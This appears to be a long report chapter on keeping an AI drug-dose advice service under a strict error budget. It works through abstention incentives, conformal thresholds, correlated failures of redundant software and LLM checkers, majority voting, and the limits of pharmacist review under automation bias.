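Kalai and colleagues also show mathematically why models produce false statements after the first stage of training, even if the training text contains no errors. For example, a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in the text. Under simplified assumptions, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but accuracy scores discourage developers from training it that way.

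Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When they did this, the consistency check improved the score of all four models at every penalty, including zero. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. The dose service needs a much stricter threshold than either penalty implies.

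Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the explanation based on incentives. They argue that a language model has no access to the world and no internal sign that its output has stopped being factual, so it will always fill gaps with plausible fiction. On this view, "I don't know" is just another phrase that a model learns to produce in certain contexts, and changing the incentives can't remove the cause of false answers. Their solution is an outside program that checks each claim against a structured body of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. In their experiments, this prevented all false answers.

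Contrary to the strong form of this objection, the evidence shows that a model can learn to abstain usefully without an outside checker. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2 per cent of the SimpleQA questions and made far fewer errors than o4-mini. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. But Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that better incentives don't give a model facts it lacks, and confident errors of the kind in RadSaFE-200 may well persist. An outside checker, too, can only confirm claims that its body of facts covers.

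Another objection is commercial. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that people would abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30 per cent of their questions. This is a serious problem for a general chatbot, but a smaller one for a service that advises on drug doses and can pass those questions to a pharmacist.

It is also unclear how much of the overconfidence comes from benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues show that common scoring rules reward guessing, but they did not train two otherwise identical models under different rules to measure the effect.

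### Asking the model what is missing

An operator that can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt that tells a model to list the evidence it has and lacks, judge whether it has enough, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it doesn't. Four models each answered 300 medical questions, once with this prompt and once with an ordinary one. Many of the questions left out important details.

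An answer counted as "unsafe overconfident" if it gave a definite diagnosis or plan when the information was insufficient or contradictory, without clearly stating the uncertainty or asking for what was missing. According to the main grader, the language model GPT-5.4-nano, the share of such answers fell from 49.3 to 24.7 per cent. Afrasyab also measured how often the models gave the right diagnosis in cases that contained enough information.

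| Model | Unsafe overconfidence, ordinary prompt | Unsafe overconfidence, new prompt | Change in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | −7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | −58 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | −2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | −10 points |

GPT-5.5 achieved the improvement with almost no loss of correct diagnoses, while Gemini stopped diagnosing most of the cases it could have solved. Across all 330 complete cases, the share diagnosed correctly fell from 80.3 to 50.3 per cent. That 30-point fall is larger than the simple average of the four models' losses, about 19 points, so Gemini's cases presumably made up more than a quarter of the total. A single language model graded the diagnoses, and no clinician checked the grades.

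The size of the safety gain depends heavily on the grader. The reduction was 24.7 points when GPT-5.4-nano graded the answers and 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers. The two graders disagreed on about a third of the answers both had graded. In 1,147 of these disagreements, GPT-5.4-nano rated the answer unsafe and Sonnet rated it safe, while the reverse happened in only 15.

Physicians who didn't know which model or prompt had produced an answer mostly agreed with Sonnet's grades. In a sample of 120 answers, the majority of three physicians considered 6.7 per cent unsafe, while GPT-5.4-nano flagged 44 per cent. Two physicians also reviewed answers on which the graders had disagreed, and agreed with Sonnet on all 46 they could judge. Afrasyab excluded a third physician's ratings of this set as unreliable. In another sample, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six answers that most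 physicians considered unsafe, but also 45 per cent of the safe ones. The figures of 49.3 and 24.7 per cent are therefore probably much too high as estimates of how often the models gave unsafe answers.

The improvement seems real. A prompt with the same headings but no instruction to withhold a diagnosis had a smaller effect, and one that told the model to commit to an answer raised unsafe overconfidence to 79.8 per cent, so the grader was not just rewarding the headings. With the new prompt, the share of answers requesting missing information also rose from 10.6 to 63.8 per cent.

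### Conformal guarantees

*Conformal* methods use a sample of graded answers to set a confidence threshold with a mathematical guarantee. In 2024, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues used them to decide when a language model should abstain. The methods work with any of the confidence scores above and leave the model unchanged.

The operator collects n questions of the kind users ask, has the model draft an answer to each, and gets pharmacists to grade the drafts. For each possible threshold, it counts the dangerous drafts that would get through, k. It then picks the lowest threshold for which

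(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the error rate it wants, provided that every higher threshold also passes. The guarantee is that the next user's question will get a dangerous answer with probability no higher than α. With 9,999 graded questions and a target of 1 in 1,000, for example, the threshold may let through at most nine dangerous drafts.

The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or its scores are uncalibrated, as long as the graded questions and the new one are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that the new question could just as well have been one of the graded ones. This assumption fails if the mix of users changes or a new medicine reaches the market. The operator also has to set the threshold again if it replaces the model.

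The method guarantees a limit on the error rate, but the service may answer too few questions to be useful. To reach the dose service's limit of 1 in 20,000, the operator needs at least 19,999 graded questions and a threshold that stops every dangerous draft among them. If 1 in 100 drafts were dangerous, there would be about 200 to stop. If the model were more confident in one of these than in 95 per cent of its sound drafts, a threshold high enough to stop it would let the service answer only about 5 per cent of questions.

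The guarantee also holds only on average over the samples the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too low. To be 95 per cent confident that the chosen threshold meets the limit, the operator would need about 60,000 graded questions, the same number as in an ordinary test with no failures.

Like the overall error budget, the guarantee applies to a question drawn at random from all groups, so it can hold even when the error rate in one group is high. For example, the model might be as confident about infants as about adults but wrong about infants much more often.

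The operator can restore the guarantee for infants by using graded questions about infants alone to set a separate threshold for them. To meet the limit of 1 in 100,000 derived earlier for infants, it would need at least 99,999 of these questions, which parents take ten years to ask.

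## Independent checks and redundancy

A filter that relies on a model's own confidence lets through the mistakes the model is confident about. A check that works differently may stop them. Several imperfect checks together can stop far more mistakes than any one of them, but the gain is smaller when they miss the same ones.

### Two checks, two results

Suppose the hypothetical dose service's model writes 1 dangerous draft in 100. The error budget allows 1 dangerous answer in 20,000, so the operator needs a 200-fold reduction. It adds two checks, each of which misses 5 per cent of dangerous drafts, and withholds any draft that either check flags. If the checks miss errors independently, the rate of dangerous answers is

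0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000025,

or 1 in 40,000, which is half the budget. But if the second check misses half of the errors that got past the first, the rate is

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00025,

or 1 in 4,000, five times the budget. The second check could still miss only 5 per cent of all dangerous drafts, so testing each check separately would not reveal the problem. To meet the budget, the second check may miss no more than 10 per cent of what the first one missed.

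A *common-cause failure* occurs when several safeguards fail together for the same reason. For example, two checks that use the same outdated reference text will both pass a dose that the regulator has since lowered. If the error rate after the first check is 1 in 2,000 and that text accounts for half of the remaining errors, adding more checks that use the same text can't bring the rate below 1 in 4,000.

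Assuming that the two checks are independent greatly reduces the testing required. If each check catches all of about 60 dangerous drafts, its miss rate is below 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and the operator can multiply the two rates to estimate how often both miss the same draft. Without that assumption, the operator has to show that the pair together misses fewer than 1 dangerous draft in 200, which takes about 600 dangerous drafts, each caught by at least one check. If 1 draft in 100 is dangerous, pharmacists would have to grade about 60,000 drafts to find 600, as many as a test of the whole service requires.

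Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. If two checks each independently flag 5 per cent of sound drafts, together they withhold nearly 10 per cent, or about 97,000 a year. On the earlier assumptions about refusals, withholding these drafts would lead to nearly ten serious injuries a year unless the service referred those users to a pharmacist.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

A second copy of a program has the same design faults as the first, but a separately written version might not. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the benefit of extra versions depends on how far design faults cause independent failures. Design faults can also defeat redundant hardware. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that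 crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

In *N-version programming*, several teams each write their own program to the same specification, working separately, and the system compares the results. The Airbus A310 had two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their results differed by more than a set amount. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when the results of its two programs differed. With three or more versions, the system can take a majority vote.

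Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Students at two US universities wrote 27 programs that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the main experiment, which used one million tests. A separate, heavily tested program supplied the right answers.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 per cent of the tests. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

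In one pair, a program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from the University of California failed all of the same tests. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. As a backup for the Virginia program, the California program would have failed every time it was needed. Comparing their outputs might still have revealed some of the errors. Each program produced 241 results per test and failed if any of them was wrong, so the two may have been wrong in different ways.

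Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong result when a computer rounds its numbers. At least two programs overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that testing may remove one-off mistakes more easily than shared ones. In a later analysis of faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the conditions under which programmers work would do little to prevent correlated failures.

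Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment covered only one small application, written mostly by programmers with less than a year's experience outside their degrees. It showed that extra versions can be much less useful than they would be if the versions failed independently, though not that they are useless. That is reason enough for an operator to measure how often its checks miss the same errors.

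That measurement is possible at the dose service's permitted error rate but not at aviation's lower rate. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

### How often language models make the same mistake

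Different companies train their language models on much of the same public text, so the models may share misconceptions. Researchers measure how much the models' errors overlap in several ways. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong. They have five of those questions in common, and they give the same wrong answer to four of the five. When both are wrong, they therefore agree 80 per cent of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides by the number of questions that at least one model gets wrong, which here gives 4 out of 15, or 27 per cent. An operator that uses the second model to check the first needs to know what share of the first model's errors the second repeats, which here is 4 out of 10, or 40 per cent.

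*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On questions with three wrong options, models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. Two closely related Llama models agreed 97 per cent of the time. Models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size tended to agree more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. A more accurate second model will make fewer mistakes, but those it does make may be harder to detect by comparing its answers with those of another accurate model.

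In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. If 15 models each had an independent 70 per cent chance of being right, their majority would be right about 95 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 models in the paper was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote did not show which one.

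All these rates come from multiple-choice questions, which offer few wrong answers. Models that write free text can be wrong in more ways, so they may repeat each other's errors less often. But some dosing mistakes are easy to make, such as giving the adult dose for a child, and models may still share those.

### Repeated answers and a majority vote

The least independent check is to ask the model the same question several times and show the user the most common answer. Repeated answers can also serve as a confidence score, but here they are used to choose the answer. The vote adds no information beyond the question, but it reduces errors that arise by chance as the model generates words. If each answer had an independent 1 in 100 chance of being dangerous, a majority of three would be dangerous about 1 time in 3,400, and a majority of five about 1 time in 100,000.

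However, if the model always gives dangerous answers to the same 1 in 200 questions, repeating the questions will not bring the error rate below that rate.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined 265,000 answers from three OpenAI models released in 2025. Students had asked each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of cases. That answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. Asking the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step reduced its equivalent error rate from 39 to 28 per cent.

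The questions were very hard and the models are now old, so the 48 per cent rate is a poor guide to dose questions today. The recurring errors are more worrying. On 28 per cent of the questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every student who tested it, even though the students wrote their own prompts. Voting also made little difference in the radiology test by Wind and colleagues.

### A second model

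A second model can check the first model's answer by reading and judging it, or by answering the same question without seeing it. Answering separately is more independent because the first model's answer can't influence the second model, but software then has to compare the two answers and decide whether different wordings mean the same thing.

Either way, the second model can catch mistakes that only the first makes, but will tend to miss those they share. If it repeated 40 per cent of the first model's dangerous errors, as in the example above, comparing their answers would reduce the dose service's dangerous error rate only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 250. Choosing a different company's model helps but doesn't guarantee independence. In a small exploratory test, Ding found that GPT models and two of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than their separate error patterns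 would predict.

Using the same model as both author and judge is riskier. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange a set of blocks and then judged the plans. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans, a miss rate of 84 per cent, and rejected only 1 of the 55 valid ones. Newer models may be much better judges, but an operator can find that out only by testing them on drafts known to be wrong, because even GPT-4 would have looked excellent in a test on sound drafts alone.

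### Comparison with a retrieved source

A more independent check compares the draft with passages from reference texts. The software finds passages about the medicine, splits the draft into claims and looks in the passages for evidence for or against each one. People wrote and edited the texts, so mistakes in them should differ from the model's. But a language model often does the comparison, and it may misread a passage in the same way as the model that wrote the draft.

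Retrieval can fail in four ways, and comparing the answer with the passage doesn't reveal them equally well.

| Failure | Example | Does the comparison reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing source | The search finds nothing on an infant syrup, so the model supplies a dose from its training | Yes, if the service withholds every dose that has no supporting passage |
| Outdated source | The text gives a maximum dose that the regulator has since lowered | No, because the answer and the text agree |
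| Source that does not support the claim | The answer cites a real leaflet, but the leaflet covers only the adult tablets | Yes, if the checker reads the leaflet; confirming that it exists is not enough |
| Correct source misread | The text gives a daily total to split into three doses, and the answer gives that total three times a day | Often, but a second model may misread it too |

The operator can add missing texts, record the date of each edition, and remove editions that have been replaced. These steps don't help when the model has the right passage but misreads it.

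A checker that looks only for supporting evidence can miss a contradiction. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) gives the example of a clinical tool that reports that its sources support 95 per cent of a recommendation. The remaining claim is that the patient's kidneys work well enough for the drug, but the official label, which the tool had retrieved, contradicts it. Koomullil therefore proposes a checker that also looks for contrary evidence and blocks the answer if it finds too much.

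He tested it on HotpotQA, a public set of general-knowledge questions, after inserting contradictions into the material. The checker caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4 per cent of sound cases. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6 per cent of sound cases to catch them all. The figures come from the developer's own company, Ascendr, and inserted contradictions may be easier to spot than natural ones. With a false-alarm rate of 6.4 per cent, the dose service would withhold about 63,000 sound answers a year.

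Koomullil acknowledges that the method can't detect a false claim if the model makes it consistently and a corrupted set of sources supports it. For example, it would miss an outdated dose that appeared in every available text.

### A fixed database or rule

The most independent automated check is a conventional program that takes the medicine, its form, the patient's age and weight, and the dose and frequency in the draft. It looks up the permitted range and blocks anything outside it. Because the comparison does not use a language model, the program would stop a tenfold overdose or a daily dose of methotrexate every time it received the right inputs.

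A language model usually supplies those inputs. If it misreads "10 mg a day" in the draft as "10 mg a week", the program will approve a dose that the draft doesn't contain. Koomullil distinguishes proving that a result follows from its inputs, which a computer can do, from proving that the inputs describe the world correctly. The program will also miss errors in the database, a medical condition that the user didn't mention, and any warning for which it has no rule.

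Checking against fixed rules worked well in the blocks study. A program that knew the rules of the task checked each of GPT-4's plans and explained what was wrong with those it rejected. According to Samani and Atkeson, the number of valid plans rose from 40 to 88 out of 100. The other 12 still broke the rules, so the system could have withheld them.

Rules are less effective when they cover only part of the problem. Koomullil also tested formal rules for an AI system that manages files. These rules blocked 67 per cent of the unsafe actions he had inserted and no harmless ones, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28 per cent of the unsafe actions. He had aimed for 95 per cent, and he could see from his records which rules needed extending to stop the rest.

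*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 60 published results and finds that each remedy mostly removes one kind of error and leaves the others. An operator can take advantage of this by choosing checks that catch different kinds of error. Suppose half of the dose service's dangerous drafts give a wrong dose and half omit a warning. A perfect dose rule would remove the wrong doses and leave a rate of 1 in 200. A second check that misses 1 per cent of the omitted warnings would then reduce the rate to 1 in 20,000, exactly the budget, even if that check never caught a wrong dose.

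Arbuzov and colleagues argue that no finite set of checks can cover an unlimited range of tasks, but that a service with fixed users, sources and rules may fail in only a few recurring ways. They cite a study of computer code in which two types of error accounted for 86 per cent of failures. The dose service is limited in this way, but it has to stop 99.5 per cent of its dangerous drafts, so rare kinds of failure matter too. Arbuzov and colleagues roughly estimate that discovering ten more kinds could take about 220 times as many observed failures.

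### Splitting a task into small voted steps

Some developers claim near-perfect reliability from combining voting with very small tasks. Errors accumulate over long tasks, so a model that is 99 per cent accurate per step has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If each step is simple enough, however, the software can choose an answer by vote before moving to the next.

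*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents. The system divides a business task, such as checking an invoice against a contract, into small actions. Five AI agents attempt each action, and the software groups similar answers and chooses from the largest group. If the vote is contested, it calls more agents, up to 13. By Lyzr's own figures, the system reduces errors from 5 per cent of actions to 3.4 per million, a 14,700-fold improvement.

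The paper gives no number of trials, and its appendix derives the error rates from a formula that assumes independent errors. Demonstrating a rate of 3.4 per million would take about 880,000 graded actions without a failure. The calculation is also wrong, because the formula gives about 1.0 per million for 13 agents with a 5 per cent error rate. The figure of 3.4 is the target used in Six Sigma, a manufacturing quality programme. In addition, the system starts with only five agents. By the same formula, at least four of those five would be wrong 30 times in a million. Such a vote would look settled, so the system would have no reason to call more agents.

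Correlation makes the result much worse. Patel and colleagues report an error correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. They limit the resulting error rate to

(1 − ρ) × P + ρ × p,

where ρ is the correlation, P is the error rate of the vote if errors are independent, and p is the error rate of one agent. With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, this allows about 4,000 errors per million, more than 1,000 times the advertised rate. The paper says that 11 agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. By its own formulas, 11 agents would miss the target even with no correlation, and 13 could tolerate only about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues do accept that voting can't correct errors that all the agents share.

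*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence because the researchers ran the whole task and checked the result. Most of them worked at the AI laboratory of Cognizant, an IT services company, so this too is a company's own result. The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves.

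For each move, GPT-4.1 mini received the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The software collected answers until one led by three votes. If each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree, the right one wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k),

where k is the required lead. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a lead of three, a wrong move wins about once in a billion votes. The chance of any error in a million moves is then about 1 in 1,000. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

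The errors were not fully independent, but they were independent enough for the method to work. Two preliminary runs over the same 10,000 moves had no errors in common. In the full run, if errors were independent, the first two votes would be expected to both be wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers reduced the overlap, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

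Towers of Hanoi has one correct next move under the given strategy, and the current position contains everything needed to find it, so this result doesn't show that voting can make answers to open questions equally reliable. *LEAD* (2026) also tests one-step-at-a-time methods on puzzles (Towers of Hanoi and a game of jumping checkers). Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan, which they tested, from devising one, which they leave mainly to future work. They report promising early results from a version that divides up multiplication problems by itself, but multiplication also has exact answers.

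Parts of a dose question can be split this way. One step could extract the child's weight, another could find the reference text, and a third could multiply the weight by the dose per kilogram. A conventional program would do the multiplication more reliably than any vote. Noticing what the parent has left out and deciding which warnings matter are much harder to divide up, because there is no fixed list of steps and good answers can differ.

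Voting also lowers accuracy on a step that the model usually gets wrong. If the model has a 40 per cent chance of being right and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct result to 23 per cent. The list of steps can also be a common cause of failure. If it doesn't include asking for the child's weight, every step can be correct and the parent can still receive dangerous dosing advice.

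## Human review as a safeguard

A pharmacist who reads each draft before the user sees it may catch mistakes that the model and the automated checks share. Suppose the hypothetical dose service's model writes 1 dangerous draft in 100, and the pharmacist catches 70 per cent of them. The rate of dangerous answers is then

0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003,

or 3 in 1,000, which is still 60 times the budget of 1 in 20,000. With this pharmacist, the service would meet its budget only if no more than 1 draft in 6,000 were dangerous. At three minutes a draft, reading a million drafts would also take 50,000 hours a year, the work of about 30 full-time pharmacists.

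### Estimating how often people err

The safety of a nuclear plant can depend on an operator opening the right valve, so engineers use *human reliability analysis* to estimate how often operators make mistakes. One common method, SPAR-H, multiplies a base error rate for each type of task by factors for the working conditions, as Boring and Blackman explain. The reference page *SPAR-H* gives base rates of 1 in 100 for diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do) and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out a known procedure. The eight factors include available time, stress and complexity.

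Checking a draft is more like diagnosis. At the base rate for diagnosis, a pharmacist would miss 1 dangerous draft in 100, and the service would give 1 dangerous answer in 10,000, twice its budget. If barely adequate time multiplied the error rate by 10 and fatigue multiplied it by 5, the pharmacist would miss half of the dangerous drafts (0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5). The base rates describe nuclear operators, so they can't replace measuring how often pharmacists miss dangerous AI drafts.

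The guidance from the US nuclear regulator, NRC, includes a separate step for *dependence*, the extent to which one person's failure makes the next person's more likely. An older method, THERP, has five levels of dependence. Its formulas use P, the share of errors a second checker would miss working alone. Of the errors the first checker misses, the share the second also misses is P with no dependence, (1 + 19P)/20 with low, (1 + 6P)/7 with moderate, (1 + P)/2 with high and 1 with complete dependence. The table applies these formulas to a second pharmacist who would also catch 70 per cent of errors alone.

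| Dependence | Share of the first pharmacist's misses that the second also misses | Dangerous answers a year | Multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 900 | 18 |
| Low | 33.5% | 1,005 | 20 |
| Moderate | 40% | 1,200 | 24 |
| High | 65% | 1,950 | 39 |
| Complete | 100% | 3,000 | 60 |

These formulas are conventions, and analysts have to judge which level applies. With a newer NRC model, analysts instead examine how the first failure changes the context in which the next person acts.

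A pharmacist who reads a plausible draft before thinking about the question also depends on the model. The operator therefore has to measure the detection rate with pharmacists reading the model's own drafts, because testing how well they answer questions unaided could overestimate it.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People who search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

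*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professional screeners and radiologists were not reliably less affected than novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than the average. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most missed rare targets to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

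The effect was larger when participants were told after every image whether they were right. A pharmacist reviewing drafts would seldom get feedback that quickly, so the effect might be weaker. In some classification tasks without feedback, people broaden their idea of a target as it becomes rarer, which for a pharmacist would mean flagging more sound drafts. Reading an answer about a dose also differs from searching an image, and few of the studies used targets rarer than 1 in 100.

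The operator therefore has to measure detection again whenever the model improves. If the rate of dangerous drafts fell tenfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, but the pharmacist's detection rate fell from 70 to 40 per cent, the rate of dangerous answers that got past review would fall only fivefold, from 30 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000.

### When professionals receive wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

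*Augmentation or erosion* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

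Studies published in 2025 and 2026 cover a wider range of tasks:

- Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 US pharmacists to judge whether photographs of filled pill bottles matched reference images. Each judged 100 bottles with AI help and 100 without. Half of the pharmacists also saw how confident the AI was.
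- In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI.
- Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI's answer with passages from its sources and let them change their minds.
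- *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI.

| Task | Share of AI advice that was wrong | Comparison | Result with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a correctly filled bottle | 18 of 100 bottles | 94.6% correct without AI | 81.2% correct; 86.2% with confidence shown |
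| Reject a wrongly filled bottle | The same 18 of 100 | 81.2% correct without AI | 76.7% correct; 83.3% with confidence shown |
| Diagnose six written cases | 3 of 6 cases | Score of 84.9% with sound AI advice | Score of 73.3% over all six cases |
| Answer questions on skin disease | About 1 in 8 answers | 48 answers that were right before the physician saw wrong advice | 31 still right afterwards (64.6%) |
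| Diagnose lung samples | 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%) | Of the 93 diagnoses that matched the AI's error, 12 were right without AI | All 93 wrong |

Lester and colleagues put the share of wrong advice at 21 per cent, including three bottles that the AI rightly told the pharmacist to reject, despite misidentifying the pills. They also conclude that showing the AI's confidence protected pharmacists from approving the wrong medicine. But each group had 15 pharmacists, who each saw only two bottles that the AI wrongly approved, so the difference between 83.3 and 76.7 per cent is 25 correct decisions out of 30, compared with 23.

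In the study of physicians trained to use AI, the comparison group received sound AI advice, so the result doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. The advice was optional, but about 70 per cent of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

AI help can still improve results overall. Pharmacists' accuracy across all the bottles rose from 91.3 per cent without help to 93.1 per cent when the AI's confidence was shown and 94.2 per cent when it was not. In the skin-disease study, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the AI's and abandoned 23 right ones, which is a net improvement over a physician working alone. For the dose service, however, what matters is how many of the model's errors the reviewer stops.

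The lung trial is closest to the dose service in how rarely the AI was wrong, and its result is discouraging. The final diagnosis matched the AI's error in 93 of 120 cases (78 per cent). If pharmacists let through the same share of dangerous drafts, the dose service would exceed its error budget about 155-fold. But in 81 of the 93 cases, the diagnosis had also been wrong without AI, so most of these matches are probably common-cause failures, in which the sample was difficult for both the AI and the pathologists. A pharmacist with the right reference text open should do better.

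### Double checks of medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. In observations by Westbrook and colleagues, described in the review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, nurses carried out more than 90 per cent of the required double checks, but only about 1 per cent of checks were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's words or actions influenced the second nurse. These "primed" checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

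A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence that double checking leads to fewer errors than single checking. Most of the comparisons it covered did not establish whether the checks were independent, so they can't show how well independent checks work. In the intensive-care study itself, double checking was associated with a 30 per cent lower risk of omitted doses.

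People may also skip much of a check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation with planted errors, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. Only 55 per cent noticed that the drug had the wrong strength or form.

When a pharmacist reads the model's draft and agrees with it, the draft has already primed their judgment. To check the answer independently, the pharmacist would read the user's question, find the dose in the reference text and only then look at the draft. This takes longer and involves most of the work of answering the question.

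### Designs that may help

Reviewing only flagged drafts saves most of the labour. The confidence filter in the earlier example flags 207,000 drafts a year, including 9,000 of the 10,000 dangerous ones. Reading them takes about 10,350 hours, instead of 50,000 for all drafts. Dangerous drafts also make up more than 4 per cent of what the pharmacist reads, instead of 1 per cent, which may help the pharmacist stay vigilant. If the pharmacist catches 70 per cent of the dangerous drafts that are flagged, 2,700 get through, along with the 1,000 that the filter missed. The total is 3,700, compared with 3,000 if the pharmacist read everything.

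*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial of a related design. Seventy-two physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had inserted errors into the advice for three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The physicians also saw every case, whereas a pharmacist who reads only flagged drafts can't catch errors in the unflagged ones.

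Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's has produced mixed results. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, committing first helped mainly when the AI was wrong. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found no overall difference between clinicians who received the AI's opinion first and those who received it second (85 and 82 per cent). In the skin-disease study, all the physicians committed to an answer first, but they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted.

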